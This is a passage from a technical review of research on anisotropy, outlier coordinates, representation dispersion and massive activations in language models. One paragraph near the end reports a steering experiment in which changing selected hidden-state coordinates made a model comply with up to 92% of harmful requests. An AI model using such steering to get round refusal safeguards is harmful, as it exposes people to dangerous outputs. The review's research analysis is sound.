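*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, conflicts with clustering and with the objective of a linear classifier. To see why, suppose that vectors from two equally common classes have 768 coordinates and, taken together, a variance of 1 in every direction, so that IsoScore is 1. The classes are as far apart as possible when the difference between them accounts for all the variance along one unit vector $v$, which puts their centres at $+v$ and $-v$. Even then, the average squared distance between two vectors is $2 \times 767 = 1{,}534$ within a class and only 1,538 between classes.

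The silhouette score measures clustering by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0.001 here. To raise it to 0.5, the distance between classes must be twice the distance within them. About 60% of the variance must then lie along $v$, and IsoScore falls to about 0.002.

The conflict with linear classifiers is milder. A classifier that uses only $v$ makes no errors even in the perfectly isotropic case. But its loss also depends on the margin between the classes, and for a given total variance the margin widens as more variance lies along $v$. Training a classifier therefore favours this kind of anisotropy.

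The dominant direction in this example is the difference between the classes, so it is semantic by construction. The argument shows that an isotropic space isn't always desirable, but it doesn't justify a shared mean. A shared mean doesn't affect IsoScore and doesn't help separate classes.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested the question by training. They fine-tuned three language models on nine tasks with a loss of the form

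$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^*).$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards even variance, and a negative one pushes it towards uneven variance. IsoScore\* is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. A batch with fewer vectors than coordinates has no variance in some directions, so ordinary IsoScore would make it look too anisotropic. IsoScore\* corrects for this by mixing the batch's covariance matrix with one from a sample of 250,000 tokens. Without this mixing, performance fell by up to about 6%.

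Making the representations less isotropic tended to improve performance, while making them more isotropic hurt it on nearly all tasks and models. An older penalty from Gao and colleagues, which reduces the average cosine, changed the mean of the hidden states but didn't affect isotropy as measured by IsoScore\*. A smaller shared mean and more concentrated variance could therefore both improve performance.

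This experiment makes it hard to tell which directions were useful. The penalty pools token vectors from all layers, so differences between the layers' average vectors also count as variance. A model could therefore become less isotropic by this measure if those averages moved apart, without any change in how it separates texts. The experiment also used fine-tuning tasks, where concentrating variance along the difference between answers is an obvious way to do well.

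### One coordinate that nearly completes a task

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) looked for task information in individual coordinates. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each fine-tuned model, they took the sentence-embedding coordinate with the highest variance and classified the test examples by whether that coordinate's value was above or below a threshold. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks and four random seeds.

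| Model | Whole embedding | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% |

On film reviews, GPT-2 lost less than 0.1 points. Some failures don't show up in the averages. Pythia-410M lost nothing on one task but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% on another, about chance level. In BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M, the top coordinate was not enough for most tasks, although other outlier coordinates sometimes were. On one task, using BERT's fifth-largest outlier gave accuracy within 0.6% of the full model's.

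GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same coordinates before and after fine-tuning. The researchers tested these coordinates after the models had learned the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coordinates carried meaning beforehand. Fine-tuning may encode the task in coordinates that already vary a lot. If a classifier computes $a \cdot h$, the gradient for each weight $a_i$ is proportional to $h_i$, so the weights on large coordinates change fastest. Causation can also run the other way, because separating two classes along a coordinate increases its variance. Either effect would explain Rudman and colleagues' finding that a coordinate's accuracy rose strongly with its variance.

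The available evidence suggests that the dominant direction carries little meaning in GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Delisle and Tan's classifiers did barely better than guessing when they used PC1 alone. This comparison is only suggestive, because they used a middle layer and a different direction. A direction that encodes little about the text after pretraining can apparently become the main one encoding an answer later, so "non-semantic" describes a direction's role in a particular model rather than a permanent property.

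### Spreading out the hidden states

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) address the shared mean much more directly in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. They define dispersion as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between hidden states. They divided 100,000 passages of 512 tokens into groups by perplexity and measured the dispersion of the final-layer vectors in each group. Passages that a model predicted well had more dispersed vectors. This held for Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models on encyclopaedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the relationship was stronger in deeper layers.

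The pattern could also arise because confident predictions increase dispersion, rather than because dispersion improves predictions. When a model's next-token prediction is uncertain, it moves towards the unigram distribution, as Stolfo and colleagues observed in Pythia-410M. In $h = c + g(x)$, uncertain predictions have a short $g(x)$, so the hidden states stay close to $c$. If $c$ has length 3 and the typical $g(x)$ has length 1, the average cosine is 0.9 and the dispersion is 0.1. If confident predictions lengthen $g(x)$ to 3, the dispersion rises to 0.5, although $c$ hasn't changed.

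Dispersion also rose with accuracy on question-answering tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a dispersion of 0.08 for groups of questions it got wrong and 0.14 for groups it got right. The perplexity of the questions hardly differed. However, the wrong answers may come from fewer subjects, which would make those questions more alike and could explain their lower dispersion. A dispersion of 0.14 also means an average cosine of 0.86, so a large shared component is present even when the model answers correctly.

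Two training experiments provide better evidence. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on Wikipedia text with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\, d,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and $d$ is the average cosine distance between the final hidden states in a batch. Like the penalty that Gao and colleagues put on embeddings, the extra term mostly rewards a smaller shared mean. Another set of models had the opposite term, which squeezes the hidden states together. The table gives perplexity after 1,000 steps.

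| Learning rate | Ordinary loss | Spread apart | Squeezed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Spreading the hidden states lowered perplexity in every case, so the model did not need a shared mean of the usual length at this stage of training. It could still store its frequency baseline in a shorter shared mean, as the large Pythia models may do.

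However, the benefit was small, only 1 point at the learning rate that worked best, and the researchers chose $\lambda$ from eleven values. It was also measured after only a thousand steps, about 33 million tokens, which is very early in training. The gain may disappear once the ordinary model has had time to improve. Squeezing did much more harm, but it reduces all the differences between hidden states, including those the model needs to tell contexts apart, so it doesn't show that a shared mean of ordinary size is harmful. The researchers say they can't draw a definite conclusion about causation.

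The gains were larger when the training data mixed Wikipedia text with Python code and the added term pushed apart only pairs from different sources. At a learning rate of 0.0007, perplexity after 1,000 steps fell from 175.7 to 150.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.8 to 20.8 on code. This term mainly pushes apart the average hidden states for prose and code. Since the two have very different token frequencies, the model may benefit from a separate baseline for each. If so, the term helps by replacing one constant offset with two that depend on the type of text, and the gains are little evidence that offsets are useless.

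The study also measured dispersion in trained GPT-2 models, just before and just after the last layer's feed-forward block. The average cosine rose from 0.17 to 0.76 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.20 to 0.32 in GPT-2 large. Some language models retrieve similar contexts from a store of old hidden states, and earlier work found that this often works better with vectors from before the last feed-forward block. The shared component that this block adds may help the model predict the next token, but it doesn't help find similar contexts.

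### Coordinates that respond to topics

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) make the strongest claim that these directions carry meaning. They argue that extreme coordinates arise because parts of the model specialise in domains such as biology or mathematics, and that these coordinates can be used as controls.

When single coordinates were set to zero in every layer, the most damaging one for each MMLU subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B, which is worse than guessing among four options. Because the coordinates were removed after training, this shows that the trained models depend on them, but not that they carry meaning. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero was just as destructive, although they were nearly the same for every text.

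To find important coordinates without this slow search, Roh and colleagues averaged each coordinate over the tokens of a prompt, took the absolute value, and averaged again over layers and prompts. The 100 highest-scoring coordinates included 89% of the ten that did the most damage. They then examined which tokens had the highest values.

Coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B ranked first for both biology and mathematics. Its value, averaged over layers, was about 2,044 at the start marker and 326 at the next token. The next highest values were mostly for words about the topic, such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular" in a question about respiration. The researchers conclude that the coordinate captures the domain of the text.

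Their figures suggest something more limited, that this single coordinate contains a massive activation at the start marker, an offset that most tokens share, and a smaller variation that rises at topic words. Its average magnitude in biology prompts was 115. Excluding the first two tokens of a 150-token prompt would lower that average to about 100, compared with 147 at "biology". The variation doesn't identify the topic, since the value was 147.3 at "biology" and 146.6 at "mathematics".

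Other coordinates distinguish subjects better. In biology prompts, coordinate 2106 reached its highest values, around 40, at words such as "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "glycerol". In biology text, 73% of its top 100 tokens were biological terms, whereas in mathematics text most were general words. Coordinate 1068, by contrast, responded to "the", "is" and "to". Some evidence also suggests that the damage from removing a coordinate depends on the subject. Removing the coordinate that ranked fifth for a subject lowered the score on that subject by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 points when the removed coordinate ranked fifth for a different, randomly chosen subject.

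But these more specific coordinates are mostly not massive activations. A value of 40 is well below the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues set, and the coordinate ranked 100th in biology had an average magnitude of 1.9, not far above the average of 1.2 for all coordinates. Coordinate 535 is more typical of massive activations. Its value was 932 at the start marker and at most about 15 elsewhere, and its highest later values were on words as varied as "molecules", "is" and "because".

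The steering experiments have a similar limitation. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Here the vector is the average difference between prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it got wrong. Applying it only to selected coordinates raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.51 for the whole vector. But the 3.1-point gain depends on choosing the best number of coordinates separately for each subject, with only 50 test questions per subject. When the number was the same for all subjects, the gain fell to 1.47 points with 100 coordinates and 2.1 with 500, which is more than a fifth of the total.

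In another experiment, they steered a model towards complying with harmful requests. It complied with up to 92% of them when they changed the selected coordinates, less than 60% when they changed the same number of random ones, and 84% when they changed all coordinates. The selected coordinates clearly influence behaviour strongly. Part of their advantage over random coordinates may come from size, since the steering vector is probably largest in coordinates that are already large.

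These results show that large coordinates can carry meaning, which is a reason not to discard them all. They don't show that the massive activation at the start marker or the shared offset carries any. To separate the parts of coordinate 334, one could keep its values at the first two tokens, replace its values at all later tokens with their average, and measure accuracy again. Any drop in accuracy would come from removing the variation between later tokens, the only part that could carry information about what a particular word or text is about.
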